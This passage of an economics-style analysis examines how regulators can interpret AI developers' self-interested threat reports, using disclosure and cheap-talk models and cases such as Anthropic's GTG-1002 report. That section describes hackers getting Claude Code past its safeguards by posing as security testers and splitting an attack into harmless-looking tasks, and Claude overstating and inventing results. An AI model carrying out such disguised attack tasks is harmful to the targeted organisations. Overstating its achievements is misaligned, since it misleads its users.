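Unravelling also fails if readers give silent companies the benefit of the doubt. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. If unravelling had worked, senders would have shown every number above 1, and receivers would have treated silence as a 1.

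Instead, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender reported nothing. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would respond, and on average they were right. Withholding was therefore mostly a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting.

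Some companies will keep quiet even if most readers are sceptical. Suppose a share *n* of readers are trusting and rate every silent company 0.5, the rest reason as Grossman's buyer does, and a company cares about its average rating. Let *t* be the rating at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. A silent company's average rating is *n*/2 + (1 − *n*)*t*/2, and setting this equal to *t* gives *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*). The worst sixth of companies therefore stay silent if one reader in five is trusting, rising to the worst third if half are.

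*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews research showing that good food products tend to carry voluntary nutrition labels, bad ones often don't, and mandatory labels change what people buy. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, they would have learned little from the mandatory labels. The paper also warns that AI developers can be selective about what they include in benchmark disclosures and model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits.

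Officials may be more suspicious than the players in an experiment, because their job involves dealing with companies that want something from them. But Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback, and regulators rarely get feedback on what a silent developer was keeping back. Developers also write for customers, investors and journalists, so a company can gain from keeping quiet if enough of those readers are trusting, even when the regulator is not.

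### Cyberattacks that companies withheld

Cyberattacks allow a test outside the laboratory, because outsiders sometimes discover attacks that companies knew about but did not disclose. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed on American stock markets. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before an outsider discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, an outsider discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. Companies treated the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors.

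| Average outcome | Disclosed attacks | Withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price, first three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Change in share price, first month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity index, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |

All four measures suggest that companies withheld the worse attacks, but the evidence is uneven. The three-day gap in share prices is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap in severity is close to significant but does not reach that level, and the damage estimates cover only 32 attacks. Investors may have punished companies for hiding an attack as well as for the attack itself. Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two effects and still found that withheld attacks were worse, but they could not include attacks that never became public.

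They also used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses an attack. In the model, investors mark down a silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage of hidden attacks. A company discloses an attack only if the damage is smaller than that markdown. Disclosed attacks cost 0.72% of share value on average over a month. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the markdown, the markdown is twice that average, or 1.44%. Hidden attacks cost 3.56% once they came out, and dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40%. By this estimate, managers disclose when investors already see a 40% chance that there has been an attack.

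The figure is a rough estimate, because nobody asked investors what they suspected and the 0.72% fall it depends on was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The price data are better evidence that companies hide bad attacks than of exactly when they stop hiding them.

American securities rules already required these companies to disclose attacks that did material damage. The three researchers wrote in a plain-language summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the real reason is probably litigation, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. When a requirement lets companies judge for themselves what is material, they can still keep quiet.

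Companies that disclosed were also followed by more financial analysts, an average of 14 compared with ten for companies that withheld. This fits the idea that companies disclose more when someone is likely to find out anyway, although the two groups also differed in other ways, including size and the quality of their internal controls. In most misuse cases, outsiders are less likely to discover an AI developer's connection to the harm. A bank's customers notice when someone empties their accounts, but a scam victim usually can't tell which chatbot wrote the messages.

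### Whether a misuse case is good or bad news

A company that discloses a cyberattack on itself admits that something went wrong. A developer that discloses misuse admits harm too, but it also shows that it can catch the people responsible. Readers may therefore disagree about whether the disclosure is good or bad news, and unravelling requires them to agree.

Milgrom defined one piece of news as more favourable than another if it makes everyone who is uncertain more optimistic, whatever they believed beforehand. The number of misuse cases a developer finds doesn't meet this definition, because it depends on both the amount of misuse and the detection rate (the share of misuse the developer notices).

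Suppose a developer reports every case it finds, and this year it reports 50. One official is confident that about 1,000 operations misused the model, but she doesn't know whether the company catches 1% or 5% of them. She would expect ten cases at 1% and 50 at 5%, so the report reassures her. Her colleague is confident that the company catches half of all misuse, but he doesn't know whether there were 20 operations or 100. He would expect ten cases from 20 operations and 50 from 100, so the same report alarms him, and both officials have reasoned correctly from what they believed.

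Silence is hard to interpret because a developer that publishes no cases may have little misuse, may not be looking for it, or may have found plenty and not reported it. Even a careless company will want to publish a few cases if most readers see them as a sign of competence, but a careful company may decide that publishing isn't worth the trouble if most readers see them as admissions of harm.

Developers can also choose cases that make them look good by showing that they detected misuse and that the misuse did little harm. A propaganda campaign that got few views and ended with a ban shows both. A case in which staff flagged an account and someone later died also shows detection, but it raises the much harder question of what the company did after the flag. A case the company missed involves harm without detection, and the company may not know about it. Readers should expect to see many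 more cases like the propaganda campaign than like the other two.

A reported case can also advertise the product. Ding quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so he had his own reasons to say this, but a customer could reasonably conclude that a model able to find serious flaws in widely used software would also be good at finding flaws in the customer's own. Likewise, buyers who read that a gang used a model to write effective malware learn that the model is good at programming, whether or not the developer meant to advertise it.

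An official could interpret a developer's count if she knew what share of all misuse it represented. If the company caught a quarter of all misuse and reported every case it caught, 50 published cases would mean about 200 operations. Without knowing that share, she could not tell whether there had been 50 operations or 5,000.

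## How much a self-interested report can tell a regulator

A regulator can learn little about most developers from their silence, but developers also publish a lot of text. Outsiders can't check much of it, and the company that wrote it has a stake in how officials respond. Economists have found that even a biased speaker can convey something useful, as long as the listener knows the direction of the bias.

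### Statements that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses cheap talk between a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it, when the two want somewhat different actions. Suppose a developer has found a foreign influence operation whose severity is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. The regulator wants the strength of its response to equal the severity, and the developer wants it to exceed the severity by *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, and both know *b*.

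The developer can't credibly report the exact number. If the regulator took its reports at face value, the developer would add *b* to every one, and if the regulator subtracted *b* to compensate, the developer would add 2*b*. Farrell and Rabin (1996) pointed out in *Cheap Talk* that talk can still be useful, because messages can be imprecise. If the regulator distinguishes only a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration available may be bigger than the developer wants.

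When *b* is 0.1, the developer can credibly send two messages: "minor" for a severity below 0.3 and "serious" for one above it. The regulator responds to each with the midpoint of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with a case of severity 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers the response to "minor" for a milder case and the response to "serious" for a worse one, so it has no reason to lie.

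In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives a rule that each boundary between messages equals twice the previous boundary, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*. With two messages the boundaries are 0, *x* and 1, so 1 = 2*x* + 4*b*, and *x* = 0.5 − 2*b*. At *b* = 0.25 the boundary *x* falls to 0, so no case counts as minor and the regulator learns nothing. More messages are possible when *b* is smaller and the two sides want nearly the same thing, with up to three at *b* = 0.05 and seven at *b* = 0.01.

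At *b* = 0.1, two messages reduce the regulator's average squared error by 63% compared with no message. A finer scale wouldn't reduce it further. OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-step Breakout Scale, but if *b* were 0.1 and nobody could check the ratings, a regulator could learn only whether an operation was above or below 0.3. The ratings deserve more weight than that because outsiders can check some of the facts behind them, such as a channel's number of followers or a politician's reaction.

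A developer describing a failure of its own safeguards will usually want a weaker response than the regulator does. With the bias reversed, the same calculation puts the split at 0.7. "Serious" now means a severity between 0.7 and 1, while "minor" could mean anything from 0 to 0.7. So a regulator can take a developer fairly literally when it admits that a failure was serious, but a claim that the failure was minor rules out much less.

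In practice the regulator has to guess *b*. Another outcome is also always possible, in which the regulator ignores everything the developer writes, so the developer has no reason to write anything meaningful and the regulator is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin thought this implausible when people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They added that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. That is less clear for a document that lawyers and press officers have edited.

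Comparisons can be credible even when the speaker is strongly biased. In an example Wolitzky uses, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer can believe him when he says which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

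A regulator might trust a developer's ranking of two propaganda campaigns more than its statement that both were serious. But the ranking is more trustworthy only if the developer doesn't care which campaign gets more attention. It probably does care if one involves a foreign spy and the other involves a user whom its staff flagged but never reported.

### Choosing a reporting policy in advance

A company can do better than it would with cheap talk if it commits to how it will report before it knows what it will find. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must tell the judge the result. The numbers in that example can also be used for a developer and a regulator.

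Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate, and will hold off from imposing new rules only if that chance is at least 50%. Without a report, it imposes the rules. If the developer always reveals the truth, the regulator holds off 30% of the time. But the developer can design a test that all adequate safeguards and three in seven inadequate ones pass, and publish the result whatever it is.

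Among 100 such developers, the 30 with adequate safeguards all pass, and so do 30 of the 70 with inadequate ones. A pass therefore means a 50% chance that the safeguards are adequate, which is just enough for the regulator to hold off, so it does so in 60 of the 100 cases. The regulator knows how each developer designed its test and draws the correct conclusion from each result.

The regulator gains nothing from this report. Without it, the regulator would always step in and would be right 70% of the time. With it, the regulator is right about all 40 developers that fail and 30 of the 60 that pass, which is still 70%. The regulator would do better if it could commit in advance to stepping in unless the safeguards were at least 75% likely to be adequate. The developer could then let only one in seven inadequate safeguards pass, and the regulator would hold off 40% of the time and be right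 90% of the time.

All this requires the developer to stick to its policy after seeing the result. A developer that has just learned that its safeguards are inadequate would still prefer to reassure the regulator. If it is free to do so, the regulator will expect it to, learn nothing from the reassurance, and step in every time. The chance of avoiding intervention therefore falls from 60% to zero for a developer that can't commit to its policy.

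Kamenica and Gentzkow listed several settings where people can bind themselves. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. The sender may even withhold some results, as long as the receiver knows which test it ran and can check whatever it does show, because the receiver will read a missing result as bad news, by the unravelling argument.

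Threat reports meet neither condition. Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases after seeing them, and outsiders don't know which searches a company ran or how sensitive its detectors were. Wolitzky calls the assumption of commitment "often inappropriate" in general. A developer would come closer to commitment by announcing a test of its safeguards before running it and having someone else publish the result.

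The model is still useful without commitment, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other way of communicating would serve the sender better. In the example, a developer can't make a regulator that reasons correctly hold off more than 60% of the time, however skilfully the developer writes. A regulator with these beliefs that was reassured by 90% of developers would be too trusting.

### Signals that cost something

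A costly signal works differently, because a careless company would not find it worth sending. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, as Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise it, able workers find it easier than others to get educated. Employers can therefore treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

Suppose that a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to any developer. Opening its case files to outside investigators would cost a careful developer 4 and a careless one 15, because the investigators would find more wrong with the careless one. Only the careful developer would invite them in, so the regulator could tell the two apart. If it cost both developers 4, both would do it, and the regulator would learn nothing. A long, polished report may be expensive, but a careless developer can pay for one just as easily as a careful one, so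 publishing it doesn't show the regulator which kind of developer it is.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report describes a credible signal as a pledge or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The delay cost Anthropic early sales. But a company whose product wasn't ready would also have released it late, and could have given the same explanation.

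*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a range, with most real communication in between. A threat report contains statements from several points on that range.

| What the company publishes | Can outsiders check it? | Does it cost a careless company more? |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a state behind an operation | Partly, if other investigators have evidence | Probably not |
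| Indicators of compromise | Yes, against their own records | Somewhat, since it takes a real investigation |
| An admission that a safeguard failed | Rarely | Probably, if it leads people to look for other failures |
| A promise to improve | Not at the time | Only if outsiders can later see whether the company kept it |

Naming a state can provoke retaliation, but OpenAI has few Russian customers to lose by blaming Russians because it doesn't allow access from Russia. A careless developer would also run about the same risk as a careful one. An attribution can therefore be correct and important without being evidence about how good the company's safeguards are.

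Indicators of compromise are the most useful of the four as evidence that an attack happened. If a company invented a malicious domain name, security teams would search for it, find nothing and start asking questions. A report without indicators is harder to interpret, because a company may leave them out to protect an investigation or because it has little evidence. Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report had none. Even a full list of indicators covers only the attacks that the company caught.

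Few companies would invent their own failures, so an admission is usually true. OpenAI's admission that it had missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account was informative, but hiding the account would have been risky because the police were already investigating and might have found it themselves. A company can also admit a small failure to make readers believe the rest of its report.

A promise's value as a signal depends on its wording. Anyone will be able to see whether OpenAI publishes its promised Community Safety Report on time, so the company would face consequences for missing the date. But almost any figure would satisfy its promise of "relevant data". A promise to publish the number of accounts banned for violence would have been a stronger signal.

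Costlier and more checkable signals aren't always better overall. CSET warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. A developer that published every prompt in a fraud case would be easier to believe, but it might expose the victims and teach other criminals the method.

### Punishing half the truth

Many misleading reports contain no false statements. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) cite a cruise line that pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of its concern for the environment. It had installed the equipment on three of its 26 ships, all of them in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

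They also describe a voluntary American programme for reporting greenhouse gases. The electricity companies that took part reported reductions between 1995 and 2003, but their actual emissions rose, while companies outside the programme cut theirs. The rules let participants report on single projects and leave out their total emissions. Similarly, a company writing a threat report describes individual cases and can leave out its overall record.

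Lyon and Maxwell modelled an obvious remedy, which is to check such reports and punish companies that hide bad news behind good news. In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which succeeds or fails, and it may or may not know the results. It can withhold a result but can't lie about one. If the firm reveals a success and omits the other result, a watchdog may investigate and will penalise the firm if it finds a hidden failure. The watchdog does not penalise a firm that reveals nothing.

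Suppose a developer has two safeguards, one against fraud and one against hacking, and its rating is the number of safeguards the regulator expects to be working. The developer has a 50% chance of knowing how each safeguard performed. In this case, it knows that one worked and the other failed. The table shows the developer's expected payoff from each choice if the regulator initially thought each safeguard had an 80% chance of working, and if it thought the chance was 30%. The penalty is a 50% chance of losing 2, which is an average loss of 1.

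| What the developer does | Well-regarded developer (80%) | Poorly regarded developer (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals only the success, with no penalty | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Reveals only the success, with the penalty | 0.80 at most | 0.30 at most |
| Reveals both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reveals nothing, with the penalty | 1.27 | 0.35 |

Without a penalty, both developers reveal only the success. With a penalty, the poorly regarded developer reveals both results, because the regulator already expects the worst of it and silence would earn it only 0.35. The well-regarded developer stops publishing; Lyon and Maxwell write that such firms "clam up". The regulator thinks well of this developer and can't tell whether it is hiding a failure or has nothing to report, so the developer does better by staying silent than by revealing both results.

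The outcome changes if the regulator knows that the developer is well informed. When the developer's chance of knowing each result rises from 50% to 90%, silence is worth only about 0.57 to the well-regarded developer, so that developer reveals both results. In this example, the change happens at 75%. Punishing partial openness is therefore more likely to work on OpenAI or Anthropic than on a start-up without an investigations team.

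Lyon and Maxwell concluded that governments have a reason to push companies to monitor themselves properly, because monitoring makes outside audits more effective. Companies may not do this on their own. In their model, a firm gains nothing by installing a monitoring system that everyone knows about, because its later silence will look more suspicious.

The evidence from other industries fits the model only loosely. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as risky firms becoming more open under scrutiny. But longer disclosures don't necessarily contain more bad news. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, describe firms that disclose relatively harmless effects to look transparent while hiding how they really perform. A developer could do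 the same by publishing many cases of unsuccessful comment spam.

### Writing for several readers at once

A developer publishes the same threat report for everyone, including investors, customers, security teams and regulators. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a statement can be more credible when made publicly to two audiences than when made privately, if the speaker is tempted to mislead them in opposite directions.

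Suppose a developer's model gives hackers either a lot of uplift or only a little. Investors like powerful models and regulators worry about them. Convincing investors that the model is powerful is worth 5 to the developer if it is true, but only 2 if it is false, because customers will soon be disappointed. The developer loses 3 if the regulator is convinced that the model is powerful, whether or not it is.

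In private, the developer would always tell investors that the model is powerful and always tell the regulator that it isn't, so neither audience would have reason to believe the developer. In public, calling the model powerful brings a net gain of 2 if the claim is true and a net loss of 1 if it is false. The developer does best by telling the truth either way, so both audiences can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It fails if the investors matter too much. For example, if fooling them were worth 4 instead of 2, the developer would gain by exaggerating in public too.

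A regulator has some reason to trust a developer's claims about uplift more than its claims about safeguards. Investors and regulators both like to hear that safeguards work, so neither gives the developer a reason not to overstate how well they work. For example, Anthropic's statement that a criminal's attempts to reach an unreleased model had all failed was good news for both audiences.

The developer may also prefer to be vague. If investors assume the model is powerful unless told otherwise, and the regulator assumes it is not, a vague report leaves both beliefs in place. In the example, a developer with a powerful model gets 5 from investors and avoids the loss of 3. A developer with a weak model gets 2 from investors without alarming the regulator. Both do better than if they told the truth. A regulator should therefore be wary when a report describes an attack at length but is vague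 about how much the model contributed.

Security teams can keep a developer honest in another way. A developer usually wants them to stop the attackers, so it has reason to give them accurate information, and it can't give the regulator a different account in the same document. But if the developer has more to lose from the regulator's reaction, or from a lawsuit, it may make the whole report vague, and the security teams lose information they would have received in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it.

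In their model with two possible states of the world, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008) found in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* that this no longer holds with three states. A developer might then be frank with regulators and security teams separately, yet publish nothing that either could believe. For some kinds of misuse, an official may learn more from a confidential briefing than from the published report, even though a briefing lacks the restraint that other readers can place on what the developer says.

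## What developers may want from regulators

The calculations about cheap talk assumed that the regulator knew whether a developer wanted a stronger or weaker response, but in practice the regulator has to guess. A company that hopes for tighter rules on its competitors may exaggerate a threat, while one that fears rules on itself may play down the same threat. A regulator that corrects for the wrong bias ends up further from the truth than if it had taken the report literally.

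### Four motives

Economists have similarly asked why companies sometimes cut pollution more than the law requires. Innes and Sam (2008) list several possible reasons, such as deterring campaigns for tighter standards, encouraging standards that cost competitors more, avoiding lawsuits and getting fewer inspections.

An AI developer could have similar reasons to publish threat reports. It may want to head off new rules by showing that it already deals with misuse. It may expect new rules regardless and want them to resemble its existing practice. It may want rules that burden its rivals. Or it may have found something dangerous and think people should know about it.

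| Motive | What the company would tend to publish | When it would tend to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Heading off rules | Cases in which misuse did little harm and the company stopped it | When a law looks likely |
| Shaping rules | Cases that support its own proposals, with references to them | While officials are consulting or drafting |
| Burdening rivals | Dangers that come from competitors or their kind of product | When restrictions on those competitors are under discussion |
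| Warning in good faith | Details that defenders can use, including facts that embarrass the company | As soon as it is safe, whatever legislators are doing |

A rule can benefit a company even if the company has to obey it. Suppose a licensing rule would cost every developer 2 units, and smaller developers couldn't afford it, so the largest developer would take over customers worth 5 units. The largest developer would have a net gain of 3 units and might campaign for the rule on safety grounds. It might also be right that the rule would make people safer.

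One report can serve several of these purposes. An investigator may write up a case to warn hospitals, a policy team may add the introduction, and an executive may decide when to publish it.

### Doing just enough to stop a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) worked out how much companies must do voluntarily to prevent a campaign for a law. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to pay for a political campaign, in which both sides lobby. The public's expenses include finding out how the pollution affects people, learning which remedies work and agreeing on what to ask for.

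Suppose a law against some kind of AI misuse would be worth 10 to the public, and fighting for it would cost 4. The public can then expect a net gain of 6 from a campaign. If developers voluntarily take steps worth 6.1, the public does better by accepting them, so the campaign never starts. If each unit of protection costs developers 1 to provide, they also gain, because they spend 6.1 instead of 10 and save what they would have spent on lobbying.

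The more a campaign costs, the less developers need to do to stop it. If it costs 9, steps worth just over 1 will stop it, and if it costs 10 or more, developers needn't do anything. If it costs only 1, they would have to take steps worth more than 9, and might prefer to risk what the legislature decides.

Maxwell and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, preemption leaves both the companies and the public better off than a political fight would. Preemption is harder when companies can't coordinate, because each would rather let the others pay. Maxwell and colleagues therefore thought competition law should let companies agree on voluntary steps.

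The researchers also tested the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict at the time. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which make a campaign easier to organise. People in those states may differ in other ways that affect pollution, although the researchers controlled for several, including income and population.

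The good result depends on voluntary steps that bind the developers and that the public can see. Suppose the steps look worth 6.1 to the public but are really worth 2. The public calls off its campaign and gains 2 instead of the 6 it would have gained by fighting. The developers lose 2 instead of the 10 they would have lost under a law. Steps that really are worth 6.1 may also lose value later. If a developer cuts its investigations team after a year, the public has to spend another 4 to start a campaign.

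Scepticism protects the public but hurts honest developers. If people think the steps are equally likely to be worth 6.1 or 2, they value them at the average, 4.05, and still campaign for the law. Developers whose steps are worth 6.1 are then subject to the law as well, so they have a reason to let outsiders check their work.

Publishing an alarming threat report can make preemption harder. Part of a campaign's cost is finding out what is going wrong, and the report gives campaigners some of that information for free. If the report cuts the campaign's cost from 4 to 2, developers must take steps worth more than 8 to stop it. A company that mainly wants to head off a law should therefore prefer cases that make misuse look minor or well under control.

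Companies can also bargain with a regulator directly. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter agreeing to cut pollution when the government could otherwise pass a law. They returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998).

The answer depends heavily on how likely the law is to pass. Suppose again that the law is worth 10 to the public and would cost the developer 10 to obey. The developer could provide the same protection voluntarily for 8 by choosing the cheapest method. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, then without a deal the public expects a benefit of 2 and the developer expects a cost of 2. Both would accept any deal worth between 2 and 2.5 to the public, since protection worth 2.5 would cost the developer 2. If the law has an 80% chance of passing,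 the range becomes 8 to 10.

Segerson and Miceli found that such a deal always exists when there is only one company, but that free-riding can prevent one when there are several. A later review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), cites scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when the threat of regulation is strong. If AI developers publish reports to avoid a law, they should disclose more as the law becomes more likely and less once the threat has passed.

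These models assume that people want less regulation once a company has acted voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, even though activists and officials know more about the subject and might be expected to be harder to satisfy.

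The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, so it may be weaker in AI, where only some developers publish threat reports. Participants in the experiments also judged programmes that restrained the companies themselves, whereas a threat report mostly describes what a company did about someone else's behaviour. Officials may not see that as a substitute for a rule.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

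Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) set off a public argument about why the company had published it. The report, released on 13 November, described a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September and spent ten days mapping its activity. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

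The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Software they built passed these tasks to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The copies scanned networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws they found, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person for two to ten minutes.

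Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak of the attack, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for anyone to have typed each one. But an ordinary script can send requests that quickly, and according to Anthropic the hackers' own software kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. The pace is therefore good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself.

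The percentage also depends on what counts as a piece of work. If an attack consists of 10 human decisions and 90 automated scans, AI has done 90% of it by count, even if the attack would have failed without those decisions.

Anthropic made its story less dramatic by reporting that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

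Many security specialists complained that they couldn't use the report. The Stack, a technology news site, collected their reactions. One consultant, who posts as Kostas T, called it "90% Flex 10% Value" because it contained no indicators of compromise. Another specialist, djnn, wanted domain names, file hashes and the names of the hackers' tools, and asked how a security team was supposed to spot an AI agent in its network. The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security company Volexity published in October about another hacking group, believed to be linked to China. Volexity supplied indicators and explained why it was hard to establish from the outside that hackers were using a language model.

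Anthropic may have had less to share than the critics supposed. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools that security testers also use, so searching for the tools' names and hashes would have produced many false alarms. But the hackers' systems received signals from the targets confirming that an exploit had worked, so defenders could probably have searched for some addresses. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, and it may have given them these details privately.

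The Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded to the findings by calling for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

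LeCun's accusation makes economic sense. Developers that release their models' weights would find it very hard to comply with a law requiring them to monitor users for misuse, since they can't see most of what users do. Anthropic could comply because it sells access to Claude through its own systems. But LeCun had a stake too, since Meta had released many of its models' weights. And a company can gain politically from an accurate report, so a regulator can't judge from the accusation whether the attack happened as Anthropic described.

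Anthropic did not ask for any particular law in the report. It called for more investment in safeguards, better detection and more sharing of threat information within the industry, and it did not mention open-weight models. It said the report was meant to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. It also argued that developers should keep releasing models that hackers can use in this way because defenders need the same abilities, and it advised security teams to try using AI in their own work.

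That advice is also good for Anthropic's sales. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, pointed out that Anthropic looked like the leader in its field because the hackers chose Claude over Chinese models. Jones added that regulators prefer companies to report on themselves, and thought that Anthropic's earlier disclosures had improved its reputation. But Jones also cited research suggesting that vague or repetitive disclosures can make customers suspicious, and noted that some people had criticised Anthropic's report on the hackers as vague.

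Later reports make this kind of attack more plausible. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI itself carried out or coordinated the work. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* says attackers increasingly use AI agents to scout networks and steal passwords. Neither report identifies GTG-1002's victims or lets outsiders check the 80 to 90% figure. A regulator can reasonably accept that hackers now use agents this way while treating the percentage as one company's estimate.

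### Policy language in the reports

OpenAI has been more open about putting its policy positions into its reports. It introduced a February 2025 report by referring to its Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals published the month before. A June 2025 report had almost the same introduction, but referred to OpenAI's March submission on the American government's AI Action Plan. In both introductions, OpenAI called for "common-sense rules aimed at protecting people from actual harms" and for "democratic AI", which it contrasted with authoritarian governments' use of the technology. A year later, it still used the phrases "common-sense rules" and "democratic AI" to introduce its report on Chinese posts about data centres. OpenAI published all three reports under the heading "Global Affairs".

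The phrase "actual harms" suggests rules on how people use models rather than limits on building powerful ones. Threat reports are well suited to supporting such rules because every case involves someone using a model harmfully. They provide little evidence about other dangers, such as control incidents.

The cases also support the contrast with authoritarian governments. OpenAI says that several of the ten cases in its June 2025 report probably originated in China. China has many hackers and propagandists, so OpenAI's investigators may have found many Chinese cases without selecting them for political effect.

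OpenAI has sometimes passed up a chance to make a Chinese case look more serious. In 2026, it described a group of accounts that had posted about tariffs and alleged data theft from ChatGPT. One account had shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI wrote that this was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between the two. A company interested only in alarming Congress would probably have been less careful.

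OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from the hacking cases they reported. In October 2025, OpenAI found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. The Stack quoted OpenAI as saying that some of the attackers' prototypes resembled "low-to-mid maturity malware". A month later, in its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks, and in 2026 it claimed that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated.

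OpenAI's conclusion would help a company that wanted light regulation, and Anthropic's would help one that wanted strict regulation, but both can be right. If a chatbot helps a beginner carry out a break-in that experts have known how to do for 20 years, the method is old, but the beginner has gained a lot of uplift. The GTG-1002 case fits both descriptions, since Anthropic wrote that the hackers had focused on connecting existing tools rather than inventing new techniques.

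The companies also have different users and choose different cases, and models improved between late 2025 and 2026. A regulator can't attribute the whole disagreement to the companies' politics without knowing how much of it comes from what their investigators saw.

### Distillation and export controls

The companies' commercial interests are clearest in their complaints about distillation, where the developer is the main victim, unlike in most misuse cases. Developers distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission.

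On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that the memo also discussed how fast China was building electricity capacity and how fast ChatGPT was growing. Both subjects could help persuade Congress that the American AI industry deserves its support, though neither is evidence of copying. Google also complained publicly about a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests.

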